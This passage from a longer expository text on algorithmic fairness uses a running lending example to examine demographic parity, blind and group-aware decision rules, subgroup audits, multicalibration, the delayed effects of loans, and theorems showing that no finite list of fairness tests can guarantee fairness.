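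A result that bad reflects the particular algorithm as well as its blindness to the protected attribute. Selection rates change in jumps as people cross a threshold, which makes them hard to optimise directly, so most methods use a smooth approximation instead. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether minimising such approximations leads to the best rule depends on how the approximation for accuracy interacts with the one for fairness. Two approximations that work separately may therefore fail when combined.

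### The best blind rule

Song and colleagues also state what the best rule looks like with and without the attribute. In the lender's terms, the best blind rule under parity approves an applicant when

r(x) > t + λ · (P(T | x) − k).

Here r(x) is the blind score, t is the ordinary threshold, and P(T | x) is the chance that someone with features x belongs to T. λ controls how strongly the rule corrects for group, and k is a constant. If the lender knows each applicant's group, it uses the score for that group, and P(T | x) becomes 1 for people in T and 0 for people in S. The formula then gives one threshold for each group, and with t = 0.47, λ = 0.3 and k = 0.5, these are 0.62 and 0.32, as before.

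When the rule can't use the attribute, each person's threshold depends on how much they look like a member of T. If λ stayed at 0.3, an applicant with a 90% chance of belonging to T would need a score of 0.59, and one with a 10% chance would need 0.35. A person in S who looks like someone in T faces the higher threshold, as the short-haired women did. The best rule therefore still treats people according to group when the attribute is hidden, but it uses their probable group instead of their actual one.

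The same contrast appears with several protected attributes. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) considers groups formed by combining race and sex, such as Black women and white men. If the lender can use these attributes, each combination gets its own constant threshold, but if it can't, each applicant's threshold depends on a weighted sum of their probabilities of belonging to each combination. Hiding the attributes made more difference in tests on COMPAS, the American data on reoffending, than in tests on income data. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because COMPAS is smaller, which made the probabilities harder to estimate.

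*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the theory to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as a choice between a cheap loan, an expensive loan and a refusal. A lender that knows each applicant's group can also approximately meet several fairness goals at once. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) randomly mix different thresholds within each group. On COMPAS and income data, their method approximately satisfied parity, equal error rates and a third test together, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

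Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that the upset rankings are not a flaw of one algorithm. They require the score to have the same distribution in both groups, which is stricter than equal approval rates. No blind score can meet this condition and also keep everyone within each group in the order of the ordinary blind score, unless the ordinary score already has the same distribution in both groups or the features reveal some people's group with certainty.

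Suppose people with a particular set of features have an ordinary score of 0.5, which puts them in the top tenth of S but only in the middle of T. A new score that kept the order within each group would leave them in those positions. But if the new score has the same distribution in both groups, those positions correspond to different values. A blind rule has to give everyone with those features the same value, so it can't both keep the order and equalise the distributions. A lender that needs equal rates at only one threshold can keep the order if the same score happens to mark off the top 45% of each group.

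Divol and Gaucher show that the best blind score depends on the ordinary score and an estimate of group membership, and they conclude that this score indirectly introduces disparate treatment. They also found that, in some populations, the best blind rule that equalises selection rates refuses an applicant when the decision-maker's standard is lenient but approves the same applicant when the standard is stricter. This never happens when the two groups have openly chosen thresholds, because both thresholds rise as the standard gets stricter.

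### Parity for an estimated group

If the best blind rule relies on probable group membership anyway, the lender might instead guess each applicant's group and equalise the selection rates of the guessed groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) uses two small invented populations to prove that this doesn't guarantee parity for the true groups, even when the guess is the best one available.

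In one of them, 80% of S have scores below 0.5 and the other 20% have scores above 0.75. Everyone in T scores above 0.5, with 60% below 0.75 and 40% above it. The best guess is that people who score below 0.5 belong to S and everyone else belongs to T. With 500 people in each group, the lender would guess S for 400 people and T for 600, because it would mistake the 100 highest-scoring people in S for members of T.

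Suppose the lender now has money for 500 loans and approves the top half of each guessed group. It makes 200 loans to people it thinks are in S, all of whom are. It makes 300 loans to people it thinks are in T, including the 100 from S whom it misclassified. S therefore receives 300 loans and T receives 200, for selection rates of 60% and 40%, but the lender would report 50% for both groups.

The other example starts with a rule that achieves parity when it has the true attribute, approving half of each group at one cut-off. When the lender uses guesses of the attribute instead, the rule approves 25% of the lower-scoring group and 50% of the other. In the earlier example, the lower-scoring group gained. A lender using guesses can't tell in advance whether the errors will help or hurt that group.

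Measuring the gap using guessed group membership can also mislead, as the estimates based on postcodes showed. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes earlier work in which the error in the measured gap grew with both the proxy's error and the true gap.

Generali Lince and colleagues recommend keeping the probability of group membership instead of rounding it to a yes or a no. Their method adjusts each score using this probability. On records of 20,649 American law students and 1,994 communities, it matched or beat earlier blind methods, and guessing the group gave a worse balance between accuracy and parity. The method still needs data on the true attribute to learn the probabilities.

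They also point out that a lender willing to accept approximate parity has to decide how to distribute the adjustment. It can move everyone's score part of the way towards parity, or it can bring people fully into line where that takes only a small change and leave everyone else's score as it was. The two methods may produce similar progress on a summary measure, but an applicant with an extreme score gets some help from the first and none from the second.

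### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues accepted that parity amounts to preferential treatment when groups S and T are far apart. Suppose the metric puts two people at distance 0 if both would repay or both would default, and at distance 1 otherwise. The full Lipschitz condition then requires that repayers have the same chance of selection in both groups, and that defaulters do too. If the groups repay at different rates, adding parity forces a lottery in which everyone has the same chance, whether or not they would repay.

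The compromise described earlier, which "Fairness Through Awareness" calls fair affirmative action, therefore relaxes the condition between groups. The paper describes this as especially reasonable if distances between people in different groups are less reliable than distances within a group.

The data owner begins by giving each person x in S a set of matches in T. Write μ_x(y) for the weight of x's match with y. The owner chooses the weights to

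minimise the average over x in S of Σ_y μ_x(y) · d(x, y),

subject to two constraints. Similar people in S must have similar matches, and the matches as a whole must cover T evenly, give or take ε. The owner then finds the best rule for T alone under the Lipschitz condition. To take account of S, it replaces the lender's loss for each person y in T with

L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + Σ_x μ_x(y) · L(x, a),

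where a is the outcome and the sum covers everyone in S. Each person in S finally receives the average of their matches' chances. Since the matches cover T evenly, the average chance in S equals the average chance in T, up to ε.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the condition still holds for any two people in the same group. Between groups, the average violation is at most the average distance between matches, which is 0.30 for the lender. The table compares the result with other ways of making 450 loans when the data owner knows who would repay.

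| Method | Chance in S if would repay | Chance in S if would default | Chance in T if would repay | Chance in T if would default | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parity | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 450 |
| Parity, best choice within each group | 100% | 21% | 75% | 0% | 375 |
| Fair affirmative action | 75% | 32% | 75% | 0% | About 338 |
| Lottery | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | About 203 |

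Unlike the more profitable way of reaching parity, fair affirmative action gives reliable people the same chance of a loan in both groups. But the lender gets about 37 fewer repaid loans, and people who would default are still more likely to get a loan in S than in T. Neither method is obviously fairer. A reliable person in T has a 75% chance under both, but a reliable person in S would understandably prefer the more profitable method, which guarantees them a loan.

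Dwork and colleagues also allow the owner to leave out the lender's losses on people in S, so that the lender has no say in how the rule treats them. This could be appropriate when the lender knows little about S or has a history of discriminating against it.

"Fairness Through Awareness" also suggests changing the metric. If unequal access to resources has left some people's potential undeveloped, the strongest people in S should count as similar to the strongest people in T, even when their scores differ. The owner would look for a metric that makes the earthmover distance between the groups small while staying as close as possible to the original. Using a separate threshold for each group is a similar approach, since a score of 0.32 in S and a score of 0.62 in T both mark the top 45% of the group.

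### How much different treatment parity needs

Parity doesn't always require different thresholds for different groups, though its critics sometimes argue as if it did. One threshold is enough if it selects the same share of each group. A lottery also achieves parity without treating groups differently, as does approving everyone or refusing everyone. The theorem shows only that when selecting the same share of each group takes different cutoffs, a lender can't combine parity, the greatest accuracy that parity allows and a single threshold.

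Defenders of parity can also reply that a lender may be able to remove much of the disparity while losing few repaid loans. Most of the loss comes from the later swaps, because the lender starts by swapping people whose scores are almost the same. In the example with evenly spread scores, moving n loans from T to S reduces the number of repaid loans by n²/1,250. The lender loses two repaid loans by moving 50, eight by moving 100, and about 28 by moving the 187 or 188 needed for parity.

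A lender choosing among several equally accurate models could therefore plausibly find one with a smaller gap. The marketing data fit this idea, as does a test by Song and colleagues on consumer credit defaults, in which disparities fell substantially while predictive performance held up. But a lender that compares the models' gaps uses data on group membership to choose its rule, so it is running a simple disparate learning process. It should check whether the chosen model reduced the gap by reordering people within S.

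Better features can also narrow the gap in selection rates, though not reliably. A lender that knew only postcodes had selection rates of 9% and 81%, while perfect foresight gave rates of 30% and 60%. But in the example of past bank loans, the blind lender gave each group about 225 loans because it misjudged people in both, and perfect information would have produced a 30-point gap. Better information brings selection rates closer to what the base rates imply, so it reduces disparity only if the lender had been exaggerating it.

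Recruitment can change the base rates. If another 375 people from S applied and all of them would repay, S's base rate would rise to 60% (525 of 875). The lender could then choose at random among everyone who would repay, and both selection rates would be about 33%. But 375 is a lot of reliable applicants to find, and attracting more people from S with the old 30% base rate would leave S's rate unchanged. Fazelpour and Lipton complain that most researchers in algorithmic fairness never consider such measures, because they look for solutions only inside the algorithm.

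They also argue that the right response to a gap depends on its cause. American universities lack parity between white and Asian students and between white and Black students. The gap between white and Black students comes from well-documented discrimination, whereas Asian students are over-represented despite discrimination against them. A method based only on unequal rates would apply the same correction to both gaps.

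The most important reply is that the recorded gap may be false. In the admissions study, nearly all of the disparity came from labels the researchers had changed. With the original labels, men's and women's admission rates were within about 1% of each other, so parity had little to correct. The study also measured accuracy against the altered labels, so it counted admitting a woman whom the faculty had actually judged good enough as a mistake. Some of the accuracy that parity appeared to lose was therefore only agreement with the bias the researchers had added.

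Something similar could be true of the lender. Suppose its files leave out informal loans, which lowers every score in S by 0.30. A recorded score of 0.32 in S then represents a true chance of 0.62, the same as the threshold in T. The lender's two thresholds would hold everyone to the same standard, while a single threshold on the recorded scores would treat the groups unequally. If the lender added the missing loans to its files, it could go back to one threshold and stop asking which group an applicant belonged to.

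## What equal selection rates leave unprotected

Under parity, the lender's selection rate for S is 45%, but that is an average over everyone in the group. Divide S into subgroups and write k for any one of them. Then

P(approved | S) = Σₖ P(k | S) · P(approved | k).

If men and women each make up half of S, the lender can reach 45% by approving 45% of both, or by approving 90% of the men and none of the women. The average also doesn't show whether the people who get loans benefit from them.

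### Subset targeting

Dwork and colleagues describe a way to exploit this, called subset targeting. An advertiser shows an advertisement at the same rate in S and T, but chooses people in S who are likely to want the product and people in T who are very unlikely to. Suppose it reaches 100 people in each group, and 40 people in S and two in T click. Exposure to the advertisement satisfies parity, yet about 95% of the people who click belong to S. The advertiser can then offer an expensive loan to everyone who clicks, and almost nobody in T will see the offer. Parity fails at this later step because a click adds information beyond the fact that someone saw the advertisement.

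An advertiser can also single out part of a protected group. Suppose a population of 10,000 includes 100 people with HIV, of whom 20 have AIDS, the advanced stage of the infection. The advertiser wants to reach people with HIV, but parity requires it to show its advertisement to the same share of people with and without the virus. It chooses 20%, so it shows the advertisement to 20 people with HIV and 1,980 without. If people with AIDS are its most valuable customers, it will choose them as the 20 with HIV. For someone who learns that a person saw the advertisement, the chance that the person has HIV is still 1%, but the chance that the person has AIDS rises from 0.2% to 1%.

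The advertiser could instead refuse to do business with those same 2,000 people, excluding everyone with AIDS while turning away equal shares of people with and without HIV. Dwork and colleagues write that this loses the advertiser only a little business among people without HIV, but that is true only if a small share of people with HIV have AIDS. In this example, the advertiser loses a fifth of its customers without HIV, so parity makes the exclusion expensive but does not prevent it.

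Both cases follow from the same fact, that parity for S does not imply parity for subsets of S.

### Race and sex together

A rule can satisfy parity for two protected attributes separately and still exclude people defined by both. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be adapted to the lender. Suppose S and T are racial groups, women make up half of each, and the lender has money for 500 loans. It approves every man in S and every woman in T, and no one else.

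| Loans | Men | Women | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| T | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No woman in S and no man in T gets a loan, but an auditor who compares S with T, or men with women, finds equal approval rates. If half of the applicants in each of the four subgroups would repay, the rule also approves reliable applicants at equal rates by race and by sex.

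Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen unintentionally, because an algorithm required to equalise rates by race and by sex may do so most easily by disadvantaging one combination of the two. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods often met their targets for single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations.

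### Auditing many subgroups

With two yes-or-no attributes, the auditor can check all four combinations. Each further attribute doubles the number, so 18 attributes give 262,144 combinations. A lender also cannot satisfy parity for every conceivable subgroup, because the people it refuses are a subgroup with a selection rate of 0%.

Kearns and colleagues therefore check a large but limited family of subgroups, each defined by a fairly simple rule about protected attributes. For every subgroup g in the family, they require

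P(g) · |P(approved) − P(approved | g)| ≤ γ,

where P(g) is the subgroup's share of all applicants and γ is the amount of unfairness the auditor will tolerate. Women in S are a quarter of the applicants, and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so their figure is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. That fails if γ is 0.05. But if the lender refused all 20 members of some small subgroup, the figure would be only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which passes. Some discount for size is hard to avoid, because an auditor can't reliably estimate a selection rate from a handful of people. It still leaves the smallest minorities with the least protection.

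The amount of data an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of combinations doubles with each one. Computation is a harder problem than data. The lender in the table approves half of its applicants, so random guesses about its decisions would be right half the time, while guessing "refused" for women in S and "approved" for everyone else would be right 75% of the time. In general, knowing of a badly treated subgroup helps to predict the lender's decisions, and a rule that predicts them from protected attributes alone reveals such a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the subgroup and finding the rule are essentially equivalent tasks.

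Computer scientists already knew that this kind of prediction is hard in the worst case, even for simple rules such as "female and over 60 and disabled". Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can find the unfair subgroup in every possible dataset. But ordinary learning algorithms often solve such problems on real data, so an auditor can use them to search. If the search finds an unfair subgroup, that is solid evidence because anyone can check the subgroup's selection rate, but finding nothing is weaker evidence because the algorithm may have missed one.

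Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms to produce a fair rule, not just check one. In each round, the Auditor looks for the subgroup that the current rule treats most unfairly. The Learner then fits a new rule, with a penalty for unfairness to the subgroups found so far. The final rule picks at random among the rules from all the rounds.

They tried this on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which ones were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Auditor could define subgroups by any weighted combination of 18 attributes, mostly concerning race. It compared false positive rates (the share of lower-crime communities wrongly labelled high-crime) instead of selection rates. The game produced rules ranging from an error rate of about 21% with no unfairness to about 12% with unfairness of 0.025. A rule that always predicted low crime would be wrong about 30% of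 the time. The method works on a dataset with many protected attributes, but accuracy falls considerably when the fairness requirement is strict. These results come from the same data that trained the rules, and they concern communities, not individuals.

### Multicalibration

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three co-authors independently proposed a related test in 2017. One of the three was Omer Reingold, who also worked on the 2011 paper. Their test, multicalibration, applies to scores instead of decisions. It requires that for every subgroup g in a large family and every score v,

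P(repays | g, score = v) ≈ v.

The blind lender that used only information about past bank loans would fail, because it scored past bank borrowers much too high in S and much too low in T. To fix such scores, a typical algorithm finds the subgroup with the largest error, corrects that subgroup's scores, and repeats until no subgroup's error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

Searching for subgroups is as hard here as it is for parity, so most methods restrict the search. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that these methods usually check a list of groups fixed in advance and accept any error below the tolerance. It proposes checking every subgroup in the data and making no prediction where the check fails. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also tests a fixed list of groups and describes this as common in practical experiments.

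Companies have nevertheless begun to use multicalibration on a large scale. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) present a method, *MCGrad*, that does not require anyone to name the protected groups. Meta, where most of them work, uses it in hundreds of models. They report that earlier methods had found little use in industry, and that theirs often improves other measures of performance. Auditors also have better tools than in 2017. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) provides open-source software for measuring how far a model falls short of multicalibration, with tests on American census survey data.

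Multicalibration doesn't produce equal selection rates, as the lender with perfect foresight shows. But it complements parity, because a lender with accurate scores can pick the best 225 borrowers in S instead of drawing them at random.

### What happens after selection

Parity treats selection as a benefit, but being selected can also do harm. In the diabetes example, patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%, which is true of 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that screening the riskiest 85% of every group would mean thresholds of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have tests that do them more harm than good, and some Asian patients who would benefit from screening would not be screened.

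A loan that ends in default can harm the borrower too. Lydia Liu and four co-authors, including Moritz Hardt from the 2011 paper, modelled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, that defaulting lowers it by 150, and that a refusal has no effect. If r is the chance that a borrower will repay, the expected change is

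75r − 150(1 − r),

which is positive only if r is more than two-thirds. The effect on a group is the sum of these changes divided by the number of people in the group. The table applies their figures to the 500 people in S, of whom 150 would repay.

| Loans to S | Repaid | Defaulted | Average change in score across S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, after the hostile manager turns away 30 reliable people | 120 | 0 | +18 |
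| 150, with perfect foresight | 150 | 0 | +22.5 |
| 225, choosing as well as possible | 150 | 75 | 0 |
| 225, at random | 67 or 68 | 157 or 158 | About −37 |

As a careful lender makes more loans to S, S's average score rises, reaches a peak and then falls. Liu and her co-authors call the graph of this the outcome curve. Under parity, a group's average can improve, stagnate or decline, depending on how far along the curve the equal rate lies. In the table, parity cancels the whole gain even if the lender chooses as well as it can.

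In the same model, parity can help when the bank is too cautious. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan. The bank then breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, so it refuses people with chances between 67% and 80%, whose scores would rise on average if they got a loan. Such a bank never lowers a group's average score by maximising profit, because everyone it approves can expect to gain. But it may lend too little to S, and if parity makes it lend somewhat more, S's average score rises further.

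Whether parity sets too high a selection rate for S depends partly on the size of S. Under parity, a profit-seeking bank chooses one selection rate for both groups. If S is a small minority, the bank earns most of its money from T and picks a rate that suits T, which may be much too high for S. If S is larger, the bank has more reason to choose a lower rate.

Liu and her co-authors tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, taking Black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as 82%. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, parity lowered the average score of the Black group. Maximising profit raised it, and so did equalising approval rates among people who would repay. When a default cost ten times the profit, parity did not lower the average. The higher cost of default makes the bank lend less to white applicants, so parity requires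 fewer loans to Black applicants.

These results depend on the assumed gain of 75 points and loss of 150, and on records that may be wrong. If the records underestimate people in S, the bank has been lending them too little, and parity is more likely to help. In the earlier example, the faulty files identify only 150 of the 225 people in S who would repay. If the lender's 75 extra loans went to the other 75, the average score would rise by about 34 points, compared with 22.5 without those loans. If the lender instead chose 75 people at random from the 350 it had been refusing, the average would rise by only about 7 points.

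How the lender equalises the rates also matters. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used the same credit data to study what happens when borrowers apply again with their new scores. One of the two ways they compared of giving fairness more weight reduced the refusal rate of the worse-off group and never cut approvals in the other group. The most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was initially about 655. When repayment raised a borrower's score by 75 points, for any cut-off above about 580 there was a lower one that did at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. Some of the extra borrowers repaid and came back as safer customers.

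The other approach reduced the gap between the groups' selection rates, as parity does. It also raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to as much as 700. The lender lost more by refusing good white customers than it gained from Black customers, so it did best by giving fairness no weight.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender can mistake harm for progress. In an extreme test, scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lending more to Black applicants made the lender's later decisions more accurate, but only because many of the new borrowers defaulted and became easier to refuse correctly. This resembles an unintended version of the self-fulfilling prophecy.

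### Parity as one check among several

Supporters of parity can reply that few of them claim equal rates guarantee fairness, which is the claim these examples refute. They can use equal rates to detect broad exclusion and other tests to detect bad selection or later harm. Dwork and colleagues themselves combine parity with similar treatment of similar people within each group in their scheme for affirmative action. The reply seems right, but it leaves the other tests to detect much of the unfairness.

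Subgroup audits can detect some of these abuses. They would catch a lender that approves only men in S and only women in T. They would catch the advertiser that singles out people with AIDS only if the auditor knew who had AIDS as well as who had HIV. They wouldn't catch subset targeting based on interest in a product, because that interest is not a protected attribute. A lender that chooses at random in S would also pass, since every subgroup of S has the same chance of a loan and an audit of selection rates doesn't measure who would repay.

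Extending parity to more subgroups can also add to the harm after selection. Suppose 100 of the 250 men in S would repay, but only 50 of the 250 women. Parity for both subgroups requires 112 or 113 loans to each. Even if the lender chooses as well as possible, about 12 of the men and 62 of the women who borrow will default. Under the assumptions in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, the men's average score rises by 22.5 points and the women's falls by 22.5. The average for S doesn't change, so the lender would discover the harm only by tracking men's and women's scores separately after making the loans.

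## Whether any list of fairness tests can give assurance

A lender could respond to these gaps by adding tests of selection rates, error rates, calibration, selection rates for men and women within each group, and borrowers' credit scores a year later. Each test would catch something the others missed. But Smola and Smola proved that, in one sense, no such list can ever be long enough.

### The checklist theorem

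Many statistical tests of fairness have the same form. The auditor picks a rule c that gives each applicant x a number, averages that number within each group, and checks that the averages match:

E[c(x) | S] = E[c(x) | T].

For demographic parity, c(x) is 1 if the lender approves x and 0 if it doesn't, so each average is a selection rate. For equal error rates, the auditor makes the same comparison twice, once among people who would repay and once among people who would default.

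The theorem concerns any finite list of such tests. If the data on S and T differ at all, then even groups that pass every test on the list will fail some further test. The proof is short when the features can take only a limited number of values. Write P_S(x) and P_T(x) for the share of each group that has features x, and let the further test use

c(x) = P_S(x) − P_T(x).

The gap between the two groups' averages is then

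Σₓ (P_S(x) − P_T(x))².

A sum of squares is positive unless every term is zero, so this test fails whenever the groups differ.

Suppose the lender records four levels of income.

| Yearly income | Applicants in S | Applicants in T |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 200 | 125 |
| $40,000 | 50 | 125 |
| $60,000 | 50 | 125 |
| $80,000 | 200 | 125 |

An auditor finds that groups S and T have the same average income, $50,000, and that half of each group earns more than that. The lender also satisfies parity if it approves everyone above $50,000. But 40% of S earn only $20,000, compared with 25% of T. The further test assigns a score of 0.15 to people at the top and bottom incomes and −0.15 to people in between, and the groups' average scores differ by 0.09.

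The two tests and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% give three equations. S has four shares, so they can change without affecting either result. Smola and Smola prove that any finite list of tests can be passed in the same way, despite a difference between the groups, if the features can take infinitely many values. With only four possible incomes, a third test on the share earning $20,000 would be enough to show that the groups' incomes were distributed identically. With a fifth income level, the groups could pass all three tests and still have different income distributions.

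For features that vary continuously, the proof uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two people are. The kernel turns the difference between the groups into a single vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each test measures that vector in one direction, and a result of zero means the vector is at right angles to that direction. A finite list of tests leaves other directions unchecked, so it can miss a difference that a test pointing along the vector itself will always detect.

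### How much longer lists help

Smola and Smola also worked out how large a difference the best possible list can miss. The best m tests follow the m directions in which the combined data on both groups vary most. The worst difference they can miss is proportional to

λₘ₊₁ʳ,

where λₘ₊₁ is the variance in the next direction and r limits how much of the difference can lie in directions with little variance. If the variance in direction j falls in proportion to j^(−α), the worst remaining difference shrinks in proportion to m^(−αr). They show that r can be set to one half for any two groups. With α = 2, doubling the number of tests therefore halves the worst remaining difference, but never removes it.

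On real data, the best list needed two tests on COMPAS, 12 on one set of American income records and 30 on Californian ones to leave 10% of the squared difference between the groups, which is still about a third of the difference itself. Knowing where the groups differ helps much more than having a long list. A single test built from data on how the two groups differed did better than these lists, leaving no difference that could be told apart from noise.

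The researchers also matched the groups so that every recorded feature had exactly the same average in each group. A more general statistical test could still distinguish the groups in all three datasets.

### Tests that conflict with each other

An infinite list of tests can give assurance that a finite list cannot. If an auditor compared selection rates at every possible threshold and found no gaps, the scores would have the same distribution in S and T. Other infinite lists can establish equal error rates at every threshold, or calibration within each group. But these properties conflict with each other.

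The conflict became well known through a dispute over the COMPAS risk score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that both claims could be correct. It proved that, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score calibrated within each group cannot also give people with the same outcome the same average score in both groups. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

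The lender's figures show why. Let a be the average score of people who would repay and b the average score of people who would default, and suppose both are the same in S and T. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so

0.3a + 0.7b = 0.3 in S, and

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.6 in T.

Subtracting the upper equation from the lower gives a − b = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone who would repay must score 1 and everyone who would default must score 0. This is possible only if the lender can predict perfectly who will repay.

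A lender with ordinary information will fall well short. In the earlier example, accurate scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 in S and from 0.4 to 0.8 in T. People who would repay have an average score of 0.34 in S and 0.62 in T, while people in T who would default average 0.57. People in T who would default therefore score higher on average than people in S who would repay, even though every score is an accurate estimate.

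Parity also conflicts with both calibration and equal error rates. Calibration fixes the groups' average scores at 0.3 and 0.6, but parity at every threshold would make them equal. As shown earlier, parity and equal error rates can both hold only in something like a lottery. Smola and Smola derive all three conflicts from their framework. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can have more than one of these properties.

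### Coming close to several tests at once

These results concern exact equality, which few auditors require. Bell, Bynum and colleagues point out in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. In tests on five real datasets, they found that allowing small differences often let many models pass supposedly incompatible tests together, even when base rates differed moderately between groups.

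How far this helps the lender depends on the groups' base rates and how accurately it predicts repayment. Suppose it approves 80% of reliable people in each group, and 80% of its borrowers in each group repay. It must then make 150 loans to S and 300 to T, approving about 9% of future defaulters in S but 30% in T, a gap of 21 points. If S's base rate were 50% instead of 30%, the gap would be 10 points. With the original base rates, but with 95% of borrowers in each group repaying, it would be about 4.5 points. This agrees with an approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which nearly passing all their tests requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

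Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put an exact figure on the conflict between calibration and balanced scores. For any score that is calibrated across the whole population, they prove that

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(T | repays) − P(T | defaults)].

Miscalibration here is a weighted sum of the gaps between the groups' repayment rates at the same score, and imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps between their average scores among people with the same outcome. With the evenly spread scores, the mean squared error is about 0.21 and the bracket is about 0.30, so the total is about 0.064. The scores are calibrated within each group, so all of this total is imbalance.

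A lender that keeps the same accuracy can exchange one kind of unfairness for the other but can't reduce the total. A correction that lowers accuracy increases the total, and better prediction reduces it. The total is an incomplete measure of unfairness, though, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

There are other ways to soften the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin cite Reich and Vijaykumar's result that a lender can sometimes keep its scores calibrated while equalising error rates in the decisions based on them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal predictive value, meaning the same repayment rate among borrowers in each group, can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. The usual theorems treat behaviour, and so base rates, as fixed.

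For parity and equal error rates, Smola and Smola prove a simple limit on what approximate fairness allows. Define a reliable person's advantage as their chance of approval minus a future defaulter's chance in the same group. Then

advantage ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

The table applies this to four ways of making 450 loans when the lender knows who would repay. All figures are in percentage points.

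| Rule | Gap in selection rates | Larger gap in error rates | Reliable person's advantage | Limit on advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 30 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 72.5% chance if would repay, 22.5% if would default | 15 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Parity, best choice within each group | 0 | 25 | 79 in S, 75 in T | 83 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lender that tolerates some unfairness can still use what it knows about applicants, and the table shows how much it must tolerate. Cleaning the data first doesn't avoid this limit. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, features that carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also carry no information about repayment. They recommend choosing deliberately which kind of unfairness to reduce, and suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal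 selection rates in hiring.

### Which differences matter

Under the checklist theorem, any statistical difference between the groups counts as a possible unfairness, which is much too broad as a moral standard. The further test in the income example compares applicants' incomes, not the lender's decisions, so even a lender that approved everybody would fail it. On the real datasets, the test that Smola and Smola built from the groups' differences was most closely related to hours worked in one and to age in the other two. A difference in age between groups is not in itself an injustice, and Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the decision.

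Finite lists are also more useful for simple decisions than the theorem might suggest. A yes-or-no decision has only two possible values, so one comparison can establish parity and two can establish equal error rates. The theorem covers only comparisons between groups, so it doesn't apply to the Lipschitz condition.

Some philosophers doubt that failing a standard test shows unfairness at all. Brian Hedden argues that some of the most widely used statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden is right about automated decisions in general, but his argument does not apply to most systems in use today.

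Despite these objections, the theorem still limits what a passed test can prove. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates in ten ways, and the lender divides its applicants into 20 kinds. Each comparison gives one equation, and ten equations can't fix 20 chances of approval. Unless too many of those chances are already at 0% or 100%, the lender can raise some and lower others without changing any test result. Many such changes would be harmless, but a hostile lender that knows the tests can look for a harmful one, as the advertiser did in subset targeting. Subgroup audits make this search harder but don't prevent it. An auditor could also keep some of the tests secret.

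### Fair rules that are unfair together

A list of tests can also fail because the auditor applies it to one decision at a time. In the earlier example from Dwork and Ilvento, a household-goods company outbids an employer for some people more often than for others. If it bids for a person with probability p, an employer that bids with probability p′ reaches that person with probability

(1 − p) · p′.

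An auditor who looks only at the employer's bids sees p′ but not p, and so will find nothing wrong.

Testing the final result for parity would reveal the gap, but the obvious correction can hide a new one. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are equally qualified for a job, and 40 of the women are new mothers. The household-goods company always wins the bidding for new mothers. The employer bids for a random half of each group.

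| People who see the job advertisement | Men | Mothers | Other women | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 50 of 100 | 0 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 30 of 100 |
| After the employer bids more for women | 50 of 100 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 60 | 50 of 100 |

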